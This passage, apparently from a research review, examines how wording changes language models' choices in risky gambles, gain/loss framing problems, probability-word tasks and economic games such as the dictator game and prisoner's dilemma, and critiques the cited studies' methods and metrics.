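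Even the expected value of the risky fund can be calculated in two ways. Its average annual return is 7%, but after ten years of compounding, a dollar grows to 0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ $2.16 on average, equivalent to a steady annual return of about 8%. GPT-5.6 sometimes made the second calculation. Two models that both maximise expected value could therefore make different choices when the safe return is 7.5%.

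To test whether steadiness depends on having a clear rule, the researchers built two kinds of scenario. In three, the bad outcome is just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips. In three matched ones, the bad outcome crosses a threshold with a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Models started about equally far from risk neutrality in both kinds, and the researchers applied the same prompt changes to each.

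On a scale where 0 is the gamble's low payoff and 1 its high payoff, the certainty equivalent shifted by 0.15–0.24 in the scenarios without a threshold and by only 0.01–0.06 in those with one. In the 20-token gamble, that would be about 3 to 5 tokens without a threshold and 0.2 to 1.2 tokens with one. Risk-averse choices can therefore be as steady as risk-neutral ones. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model's choices are steady when the scenario points to a single rule, whether that rule is "take the higher average" or "never cross the threshold", and that without such a rule the model has to decide each time what matters most.

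In some scenarios, including the drought, most of the shift came from adding the line "your goal is to maximize X", where X is the relevant quantity. Because this line changes the aim, counting the resulting switch as instability is misleading. An adviser guarding against a failed harvest has good reason to switch after learning that the goal is to maximise grain. Reporting the shifts with and without the line would show how much the models react to wording alone.

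The effect of the maximising instruction also depends on how the model behaves without it. GPT-5.6 already behaves as if it were maximising tokens, so telling it to do so should change little. In the drought scenario, the same instruction specifies something the prompt had left open. The instruction can have a large effect in one task and almost none in another, even if the model understands it the same way in both. The model's prior behaviour alone does not explain why the instruction had no effect in the investment game of Lee and colleagues, where obeying it meant not gambling at all.

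### Probabilities in words

If models choose steadily because they calculate, their choices should become less steady when the prompt no longer contains numbers to calculate with. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, replaced percentages with words such as "likely" and "doubtful". They tested seven models, most of them small. In their prompts, they told the open-weight models not to reason, and allowed GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason but not to calculate expected values.

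They first measured what percentage chance each model treated each word as equivalent to. The model chose between a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and an option that gave the chance only in words, such as "likely to win $100". The word's value is the percentage at which the model chose the two options equally often. The table compares some of these values with how people interpreted the same words in an earlier study.

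| | "Almost certain" | "Likely" | "Possible" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98% | 65% | 55% | 3% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 98% | 50% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 97% | 46% | 4% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

Wang and colleagues report that the models rank the words in a consistent order, but Qwen2.5-7B valued "unlikely" four times as highly as "likely". The other low values don't necessarily mean that the models misread the words. GPT-5-Mini usually chose a known 5% chance over a "possible" win, but it may interpret "possible" as people do and still avoid imprecise odds.

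Models give much more ordinary answers when asked directly what the words mean. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven expressions. The models ranked the words as people do and gave slightly higher numbers for most of them. Their average for "possible" was about 51, against about 37 for people in an older collection of studies. Answers for this word varied widely in both groups, and people tended to choose values near either zero or 50. The two experiments used mostly different models, but 51 is so far from the value of 4 found with the choice method that this method probably measures a dislike of vague odds as well as the meaning of the word.

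In the last step, Wang and colleagues took 35 pairs of lotteries from a study of people and replaced the percentages with words, using each model's own values to match them. They tested the five open-weight models and fitted prospect theory to their choices before and after the change. The curve describing how much larger payoffs are worth stayed fairly steady for most models, but the weight on losses relative to gains shifted. For Mistral-7B, that weight was 0.57 with numbers and ranged from 0.01 to 2.26 with words, depending on which lotteries used them. Larger models changed less. The researchers conclude that models choose differently when the same odds are given in words.

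However, the rewording often changed the odds. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%. The model's values for these words were 46% and 98%, or about 32% and 68% when scaled to add up to 100%. For Llama, a 30% chance of one prize and a 70% chance of another became "likely" and "almost certain", although only one prize could be paid. Such substitutions make the odds different or contradictory, so a resulting change in choices is not strictly a framing effect. Prospect theory also fitted two of the five models poorly even when the odds were given as numbers, so changes in those two models' fitted weights mean little.

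Because of the bans on reasoning and calculation, these results also don't show how a model that works out expected values would handle probability words. The token gamble could test this more cleanly. Petridis and colleagues found that models put "even chance" at 50 with almost no variation, so a calculating model should treat "an even chance of 20 tokens" the same as a 50% chance. For "a possible 20 tokens", it would have to choose a probability first, and its decisions would probably depend on which one it chose.

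## The same outcome described as a gain or as a loss

The best-known example in psychology describes the same outcomes as either lives saved or lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes for fighting it. In one version, the first programme saves 200 people, and the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the first programme.

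Another 155 students read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people die, and under the second there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% chose the first programme, although on a plain reading it leaves 200 people alive in both versions. Prospect theory attributes this 50-point gap to a change in reference point: readers of the first version compare the outcomes with everyone dying and see each survivor as a gain, while readers of the second compare them with nobody dying and see each death as a loss.

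The effect is robust in people. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that it appears even when the same person answers both versions within a few minutes. People who notice that their answers conflict tend to want both to keep them and to be consistent. In a later online replication (*Online panels in social science research*), 73.7% of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers chose the sure option under gain wording and 41.0% under loss wording, a smaller but still large gap.

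The two versions may not be quite equivalent. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, which makes the sure programme better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. Likewise, "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, which makes the gamble better. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which the effect largely disappeared once he accounted for how people interpret such numbers. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports the finding in its title, so ambiguity probably isn't the whole explanation in people. It remains a possible explanation for language models, which mostly get the incomplete descriptions.

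### Six conversational models and seven cards

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether models show the same gap, and whether it shrinks when they can read more about the options first. They wrote four scenarios with 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, dollars (in thousands) in a reserve fund, municipal equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third of the units. The gamble keeps all or none, and the chance of keeping all is one in three in two scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two. They worded each scenario both as a gain and as a loss.

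All six models had to answer with a single letter. None was a reasoning model, and the researchers switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking step, so these results are about models that answer without reasoning first.

Before answering, a model could open some of seven information cards, which had titles such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case". The limit was two, three or four cards, depending on the condition, and in a fourth condition the model saw no cards. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, followed by the gap between gain and loss wording in percentage points. The researchers computed the gap before rounding.

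| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

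Without cards, four of the six gaps between gain and loss wording are larger than the 50-point gap in the original human study. Llama took the safe option in 84% of gain-worded runs and almost never in loss-worded runs. Each percentage comes from 120 runs, so random variation in the choices can't produce gaps this large.

With cards, 17 of the 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them, but only two, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen's with two, were small enough to count as negligible. Chandramouli and Gernand counted a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% interval fell within 10 points, a threshold they had set in a written plan after 360 early runs and before the other 11,160. Qwen's gap grew again as it read more cards, and GPT-4o-mini ended up with a larger gap than it had started with.

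It is also unclear whether the information itself reduced the gaps. Without cards, a model answered in one step, while with cards it first picked some and then answered, so the change of format may have contributed. The cards also make the gamble look worse. They describe delays, side effects and wider damage if it fails, and the models mostly opened "Worst case" and "Reliability", which repeat its risks. Because nearly all gain-worded answers were already safe, anything that made the model choose the safe option more often would shrink the gap, even if the model remained just as sensitive to wording.

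GPT-4.1's results fit poorly with a third possibility, that the cards supplied the missing half of each description. Under loss wording, the missing half is what the safe option saves, which is on the "Benefits" card. With a limit of two cards, GPT-4.1 opened that card in only 12% of runs, yet its gap fell from 62 points to 11. Repeating the test with cards balanced between the options, or with irrelevant text on the cards, would help separate the remaining explanations.

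Much of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario. When Chandramouli and Gernand excluded the outbreak, the gaps with cards shrank to at most 3 points. The models may have recognised the textbook problem or reacted to the mention of death, but the study doesn't show which. Without cards, the gap also depended on the exact wording, differing by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, between the original scenarios and two paraphrases.

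The researchers also gave the four original scenarios and the cards to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones. The figures were 66% and 70% after two or three cards, and 67% and 61% after four, with no clear difference between the wordings in either case.

This looks like the pattern in the models, but the student data can't show that reading more makes people less sensitive to wording. Students chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the loss-worded scenarios, which always came last and covered different topics. Regardless of how many cards they opened, students chose the safe option in 67% of gain-worded decisions and 56% of loss-worded ones. Even that 11-point difference could come from the topics or the order rather than the wording.

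### Changes that the chosen answer hides

These gaps depend on how a study turns probabilities into choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. Its choice is the option with the highest probability. On the original disease problem, Jev chose the sure option in 100% of responses under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, so the wording seemed to have almost no effect.

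Loss wording raised the probability Jev gave the risky option by 34 points on average. Jev reports a confidence score, which for two options equals 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the higher probability. That score fell from about 90% to between 16% and 25%, which means that the risky option's probability rose from roughly 5% to roughly 40%. That probability rarely crossed 50%, so Jev's choice rarely changed. If Jev drew its answers at random according to these probabilities, as most language models do, the gap between its choices under gain and loss wording would be within the range of Chandramouli and Gernand's six models.

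Jev always chose the sure option on an edited version of the problem, but loss wording now lowered the probability of the risky option by about 11 points. A general dislike of losses would not produce this reversal. Jev may have learned the human answers to the famous version, which would be a reason to distrust any framing test that uses only that version.

### A redescribed outcome and a mirrored gamble

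Other experiments use the words "gain" and "loss" for a different comparison. Suppose a fund holds $600 and all of it is at risk. "You keep $200 for certain" and "you lose $400 for certain" are two descriptions of one outcome, because the fund ends up with $200 either way. "You win $200 for certain" and "you lose $200 for certain" are two different outcomes, $400 apart. The second pair is a mirrored gamble, in which every prize becomes a penalty of the same size. (Chandramouli and Gernand call their reworded scenarios "mirrored", but those are redescriptions.)

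To test whether people's choices are inconsistent, a study has to describe the same outcome in different ways. Changing gains into losses changes the outcome itself. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, most people prefer a sure $800 to an 85% chance of winning $1,000, but prefer an 85% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $800. Kahneman and Tversky see nothing wrong with this reversal in itself, since people are entitled to feel differently about gains and losses. Psychologists call it a reflection effect, and have sometimes confused it with a framing effect. Fagley (1993), in *A Note Concerning Reflection Effects Versus Framing Effects*, corrected an article that had mixed up the two labels.

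The comparison that Ge and colleagues call gain/loss framing uses mirrored gambles. They had 20 models and 360 people choose within three pairs of options. In one pair, the choice is between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a sure 3,500, and the loss version puts the word "lose" in front of both. They then measured frame consistency as

1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

where *p* is how often the model picks a given option, such as the gamble. The formula gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that reverses its choice completely when gains become losses. For someone who follows expected value this makes sense. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so it is the better choice when the numbers are prizes and the worse choice when they are penalties.

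But the formula also gives high scores to some choosers that should score low, and low scores to some that should score high, as the next table shows for this pair. The last row assumes that the gamble comes first in both versions.

| Chooser | Takes the gamble, gains | Takes the gamble, losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows expected value | always | never | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains, gambles with losses | never | always | 1 |
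| Tosses a coin | half the time | half the time | 1 |
| Always plays safe | never | never | 0 |
| Always picks the first option | always | always | 0 |

The second row shows the pattern that prospect theory predicts, and it gets the maximum score. The last chooser ignores gains and losses and scores zero. This matters for the conversational models in this study because the order of the options strongly influenced their choices, and that alone could lower their frame consistency.

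The formula may also explain why people appeared far less affected by gain and loss wording than conversational models did, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. Their fitted model of the human answers to the loss versions gives close to even odds for each choice. A group that splits almost evenly on both versions scores well, even if many of its members switch answers between them.

### Reasoning and conversational models

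Ge and colleagues' other evidence for a split between two kinds of model is stronger, because it doesn't rely on this formula. Across all versions of the questions, the choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser who follows expected value. For the leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. For people the correlation was 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

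Reasoning models were less consistently steady when the prompt asked for an explanation than when it reordered the options. Four of the seven barely reacted to the request, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted much as the conversational models did. Two open models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think, shifted when the prompt asked for a mathematical explanation.

To find out what produces the split, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models. They fitted each model's choices with a curve in which the probability of choosing option A over option B is

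1 / (1 + e^(−β(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

Here *u* is the value that the fitted model assigns to an option, and β measures how reliably the language model picks the option with the higher value. The researchers let β range from 0.01, where the choice is practically a coin toss, to 1,000, where the language model is practically certain to pick the higher-valued option unless the two values are almost equal. The table gives β for prompts that state the odds.

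| Model family | Conversational, gains | Conversational, losses | Reasoning, gains | Reasoning, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In all three families, the reasoning version chose much more reliably. The two Qwen conversational models chose decisively when the gambles involved prizes but almost at random when they involved penalties. The exact figures are imprecise because there were only three pairs of gambles, but the direction is the same in every row.

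Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor. That is plausible, but reasoning models usually also work through a problem before they answer, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this extra work from the effect of training. In the Olmo pair, though, the developers built the conversational version from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already had some reasoning training and still ended up less decisive. Running one model with its thinking step on and then off would be a cleaner test. Chandramouli and Gernand ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only with thinking off.

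Ge and colleagues found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording, and another study left these models out for that reason. But that finding comes from mirrored gambles, where one option always has the higher expected value, so a model can choose by calculating it. In the classic disease problem, both options save 200 people on average, so expected value doesn't favor either one. The wording could therefore still affect the choice of a model that follows expected value perfectly, as newer models increasingly do.

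### Stated odds and lists of past outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues adapted this well-known finding by replacing stated odds with histories of 20 or 100 past payoffs. With histories, people's choices moved closer to expected value, while those of all the leading models moved away from it, and the conversational models moved furthest.

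The divide is less clear among open models, because histories also disrupted several of the reasoning versions. For the mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B, β fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains and from 403 to 0.82 for losses, while for Qwen3-30B-Thinking it stayed above 580 for both. A model may need to be larger to read a long list of numbers correctly.

A history of outcomes is less exact than stated odds, so a change of answer here isn't a framing effect. In one of the three pairs, the options are a 33% chance of 100 and a 34% chance of 96, with expected values of 33 and 32.64. In lists of 100 random outcomes, the worse option will have the higher average almost half the time, and a model that reads the lists correctly should then switch to it. Models generally came closer to expected value with 100 outcomes than with 20, which is also evidence against the idea that long prompts overwhelm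 them.

### High-stakes advice

In the only study here that tests reasoning models with both gain and loss wording, the models give advice instead of choosing between gambles. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that the investment will turn out well, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. The model answers "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

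Across seven models, the answer differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 complete cases. Of these changes, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of all cases switched between "yes" and "no". The loss wording usually made the advice more negative, changing "uncertain" to "no" in 1,301 cases and "yes" to "uncertain" in 681.

Random variation in the models' choices explains only a small part of the disagreement between gain and loss versions. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, choices differed between gain and loss versions 34.3% of the time, compared with 7.1% for repeats of the same version.

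Reasoning models did not consistently change their answers less often than conversational models. GPT-4o-mini, a small conversational model, changed its answer most often, in 63.3% of cases. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed theirs in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases, slightly more than the conversational GPT-4.1-mini at 29.2%. Qwen3-VL-235B, which also wrote out its reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 21.6%.

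So the finding that reasoning models ignore gain and loss wording does not extend to this kind of question. The likely reason is that the prompt gives the chance of success but not how much the person stands to gain or lose. The model therefore can't calculate expected value, and "uncertain" is often a sensible reply. The wording then affects whether the model gives a definite answer. There is strong evidence that conversational models, at least those released up to 2025, respond differently when the same outcome is described as a gain or as a loss. For reasoning models, the evidence comes from this one study of advice, and it would be useful to test them on the disease problem too.

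Some of the shift may also reflect reasonable inferences from the wording. People who mention the chance of failure are often worried about it, and an adviser might take that worry into account. The phrase "will not lead to a positive outcome" may also suggest harm, while the gain version leaves open what happens if the option fails. On a five-point scale, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. When the chance of success is 20%, the loss version puts the larger number, 80%, next to the bad outcome.

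Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the three models. Telling a model to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 22.8%. Rewriting the prompt to state both the chance of success and the chance of failure cut it to 6.7%, about the level of choice noise. This rewriting turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so the second result was almost guaranteed. It shows that the software around a model can remove the difference in wording, not that the model has become less sensitive to it.

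Converting every version of a problem into one standard form is still a practical remedy. Kahneman and Tversky long ago listed it as one of only two ways to guarantee consistent choices. But it doesn't settle which form to use. The standard sentence here always puts the chance of success first, and models might give consistently more pessimistic advice if it began with the chance of failure.

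## Moral, selfish and neutral wording in games between players

When a choice affects only the chooser, doing well usually means getting a larger payoff or taking less risk. With a second player, it can also mean dividing the payoff fairly, raising the combined payoff or keeping the other player from taking advantage. Many prompts don't specify which of these goals matters, so small differences in wording can influence which one the model's choices reflect.

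### Even splits and disguised sharing games

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models a variant of the dictator game. One player offers the other a share of a pot of money, and keeps the whole pot if the other refuses. Refusal can't hurt the first player, so a first player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most of the models tended to offer about half, much as the models tested by Einwiller and colleagues did with most units. Google's Gemma 3 always offered nothing.

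To measure how much a model dislikes unequal splits, Cook and colleagues use a formula based on one by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. The value of offering a share *p* of the pot is

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − α × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − β × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the player keeps. The α term penalizes ending up with more than the other player, and the β term penalizes ending up with less. If a player offers 20% and keeps 80%, the gap is 60% of the pot, so the split is worth 0.8 − 0.6α. An even split has no gap and is worth 0.5, so it is the better choice when α is above 0.5.

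For Microsoft's Phi 4, α was about 1.5, so the 80–20 split was worth −0.09, less than getting nothing. The other models had values between 1.5 and 3.7, except Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.2, and Gemma, for which the researchers could not fit a value because its responses were all zero. They compare these values with a human average of about 0.4. Fehr and Schmidt used α and β the other way round, so the correct comparison may be the paper's other human figure, about 0.5, but that is still far below the values for most of the models.

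A high α doesn't necessarily mean that a model favors fair splits, because it may have misinterpreted the game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by writing that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, so even a selfish player has reason to make an acceptable offer. In this game, a refusal gives the first player the whole pot.

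Cook and colleagues disguised the game so that the models would draw less on training data about such games. In one version, a traveller can sell leftover yen to an acquaintance at a discount, but can exchange them for the full value if the acquaintance says no. In another, a landlord can offer a tenant a lower rent, but still receives the full rent if the tenant refuses. The discount replaces the offer, and the payoffs work the same way. The table gives approximate offers, calculated from the paper's regressions, for small amounts and prompts that didn't ask for a rationale.

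| Model | Dividing a pot, as a player | Dividing a pot, as an adviser | Selling yen | Cutting the rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51% | 53% | 39% | 22% |
| Phi 4 | 54% | 52% | 53% | 16% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36% | 30% | 16% | 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34% | 35% | 13% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The rent version cut the offers of OLMo 2 and Phi 4 by 30 points or more. Llama 4 Scout offered about 46% as a player but nothing in the yen version or a similar one about a currency trader. But disguising the game didn't always make models more selfish. Phi 4 offered as large a share of the yen as of a pot of money, and Gemma offered anything only in the rent version.

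The disguised prompts also have the model advise someone instead of playing. For some models, that change alone made a large difference. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% as Player A, but recommended offering 1% when it advised Player A. The adviser prompt also states that Player A wants as many points as possible, so it changes the aim as well as the role. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 still recommended giving away half, which is more evidence that they had misread the game.

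The stories may also change who seems entitled to the money. A pot that "must be divided between us" sounds like shared property, while the yen belong to the traveller and a discount is a favour, so a person with stable views on fairness could split the pot evenly and sell the yen at full price. However, the models didn't respond to every social detail. None of the five models in the table offered a detectably different discount when the buyer was a best friend instead of an acquaintance. Fictional identities with an age, an occupation and a home town also explained almost none of the variation in offers, except in Gemma.

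### Fair play, exploitation and risk in the prisoner's dilemma

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, described one prisoner's dilemma in three ways. Two copies of a model played ten rounds with the usual payoffs. The standard wording included the game's name and the action labels "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the moral wording, the choice was between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. In the risk wording, cooperation was "safer but vulnerable" and defection was "riskier but potentially higher reward".

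In all three versions, the model's stated aim is to maximise its own total, but the risk wording adds doubtful advice. Defecting yields 5 or 1 and cooperating yields 3 or 0, so defection has the wider spread but also the better worst case. A player who wanted to be safe would have good reason to defect, despite the prompt's advice.

The May 2026 paper mostly presents these results as charts. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, an October follow-up (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the numbers for four models, with 30 games per wording. The table shows how much the cooperation rate (in percentage points) and the points earned per round changed from the standard wording.

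| Model | Moral wording, cooperation | Moral wording, payoff | Risk wording, cooperation | Risk wording, payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +0.42 | +4.7 | +0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +0.03 | +3.3 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −0.19 | −7.5 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 | +0.03 | −6.7 | −0.12 |

GPT-5.2's increase in cooperation under the moral wording is the only large effect that chance can't easily explain. DeepSeek's changes and Haiku's small response to the risk wording were also statistically reliable, but Gemini's changes varied too much from game to game to be reliable. In May, Ye and colleagues called higher cooperation under the moral wording their most consistent pattern. The pattern holds for GPT-5.2, the main model in their paper, but results from the other three models provide little support for it.

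GPT-5.2 earned 0.42 more points per round with the moral wording. This is close to the 0.193 × (3 − 1) ≈ 0.39 points per round that each player would gain if both switched from defection to cooperation in 19.3% of rounds. The moral wording therefore helped the model do what the prompt asked, perhaps by making it expect the other player to cooperate. Against four scripted opponents, the wording also shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 12 percentage points, up or down.

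The researchers also varied whether the prompt reported earlier rounds in a table or in sentences, and whether it included a summary of totals and averages. All versions contained the same information, though the summary saved the model some counting. Replacing the bare table with sentences lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 6.2 points and its payoff by 0.10 points per round. No other model's cooperation changed reliably. The largest difference was under 3 points for Haiku and 1 point for DeepSeek.

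### A vote described in two ways

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effect of wording across many models. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to choose between A and B in an imaginary vote on who lives. In the first version, every living human must choose. The prompt includes the sentence "If you choose option A, you will survive," and anyone who chooses B will die if less than half of people choose B. In the second version, those who chose B will die if more than half choose A, and everyone will survive if more than half choose B.

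Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses to the first version and 68.8% of responses to the second, or 76.5% without the refusals and unusable answers. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it. Claude models never chose B in the first version and never chose A in the second, though a quarter or more of their answers were unusable. DeepSeek's models went from 25% to 35%, a difference that could be chance.

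Wang and Zhang call the two versions logically equivalent and support this with a table of outcomes. The table is right if the reader fills in outcomes that the prompts leave out. The first version doesn't state that people who choose B survive when B wins. The second doesn't state outright that people who choose A survive when A wins, and it doesn't cover an exact tie, though that hardly matters in a vote of billions. Most readers would infer both survival outcomes, but each prompt states the good outcome for only one option: personal safety for A in the first version, and everyone's survival for B in the second.

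The versions also differ in who is voting, since only the first mentions every living human. That would include small children, some of whom would pick B by accident and need a majority to save them. This difference can't explain the result, because it is a reason to choose B in the first version, and the models almost never chose B there.

Even with the gaps filled in, the rules don't determine which choice is best. A player who chooses A always survives, so B is never safer for that player. The only reason to choose B is that it might save others who choose B. But everyone survives if all choose A or all choose B. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so a player who wants to save lives has to predict what the others will do.

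The wording is a reasonable clue to how the other voters will choose. If all the voters read that everyone survives when B wins, more of them will probably choose B, which makes B both safer and more useful. If they all read that A guarantees survival, most will probably choose A. A careful player could therefore choose differently under the two versions while valuing other people's lives the same. This defence is weakened because neither prompt tells the model that the other voters read the same words.

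The gap between the versions was much smaller in responses with visible reasoning. In these, models chose B 0.3% of the time in the first version and 25.4% in the second, compared with 5.4% and 81.1% in responses without visible reasoning. This suggests that many models chose B in the second version without noticing that A is always safe. But the comparison is rough, because the models that showed their reasoning may differ from the others in many ways. A prompt that lists what happens to each group of voters under each result would test more directly whether models miss that A is safe.

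### Suggested amounts in shared-resource games

A prompt can also influence a choice by filling in an answer beforehand. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested such defaults on seven models in two four-player games. In one game, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a shared resource, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. In the other, each player contributes 0 to 30 tokens to a common project. If the total is below 60, the project fails and the players lose what they contributed.

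The prompt contained a line such as "Your extraction this round: 18", followed by one of four sentences about that number. The researchers used the models' scores for each possible answer to calculate the pull of the default, which is the probability a model gives to a number when it is the default minus the probability when there is no default. A pull of 1 would mean that the default moved a model from never choosing the number to always choosing it. The first two columns of figures give the average pull across models and default amounts. The last three give the full probability of taking 18 tokens when 18 is the default.

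| How the sentence describes the number | Pull, shared resource | Pull, common project | Llama 3.3 takes 18 | GPT-5.4 takes 18 | GPT-5.4 nano takes 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected; "you can change it" | 0.53 | 0.41 | 99% | 96% | 73% |
| Pre-filled; "you may keep it" | 0.70 | 0.43 | 100% | 88% | 95% |
| Shown by default; "select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0% | 18% | 96% |
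| "The system suggests 18" | 0.70 | 0.32 | 99% | 94% | 99% |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose another number. Yet Llama 3.3 went from almost always taking 18 tokens to never taking 18 when "you can change it if you want" became "select whatever number you prefer". The second phrase is a request for an active choice, while the first only allows a change, so their meanings differ slightly. But the small GPT-5.4 nano chose the default more often after the same change, going from 73% to 96%, which would not be expected if the new phrase simply meant "ignore the default".

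Following a default can be sensible. It may come from someone who knows the game, or indicate what the other players will do. Whether that justifies taking the suggested amount depends on the number. In the shared-resource game, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025*X* when the group takes *X* tokens in total. If the other three players take *S* tokens between them, the most profitable amount to take is

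*x* = (92 − *S*) / 2

If the others take 18 each, *S* is 54 and the best reply is 19, so a default of 18 is good advice. If they take 26 each, *S* is 78 and the best reply is 7. Montero-Porras and colleagues included 26 because no sensible strategy leads to it. GPT-5.1 still took 26 tokens with a probability of at least 92% under all four sentences, while Llama almost never did.

So the same model can follow one default and reject another, and the wording matters only in some cases. The researchers could only use models whose scores they could see, which excluded Claude and Gemini, and they switched off reasoning in the GPT models. A model that worked out the payoffs first would have less reason to follow a suggestion. Defaults also had less effect when the researchers cut the options from 31 to three, which may mean that models rely more on a suggestion when they don't clearly prefer one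 option.

### Reading the situation or lacking a stable preference

The best argument that these models behave reasonably is that a payoff table leaves out most of what matters between people. Someone may bargain hard with a company but share freely with a friend when the same amount of money is at stake, because the friendship has value that the table doesn't include. *Same Game, Different Story*, a 2026 paper based on published results rather than new experiments, estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when a game is about sharing with friends than when it is about business. A model that ignored this difference would be a poor substitute for a person and perhaps a poor assistant.

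Models can also infer what kind of task they face from the numbers in a prompt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested models in realistic scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a related game. Adding explicit payoffs made 14 models choose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 points more often and the best outcome for the group 10.6 points less often. When given only the payoffs, most models defected. A payoff table without a story looks like an exercise from a game theory course, where defection is the expected answer.

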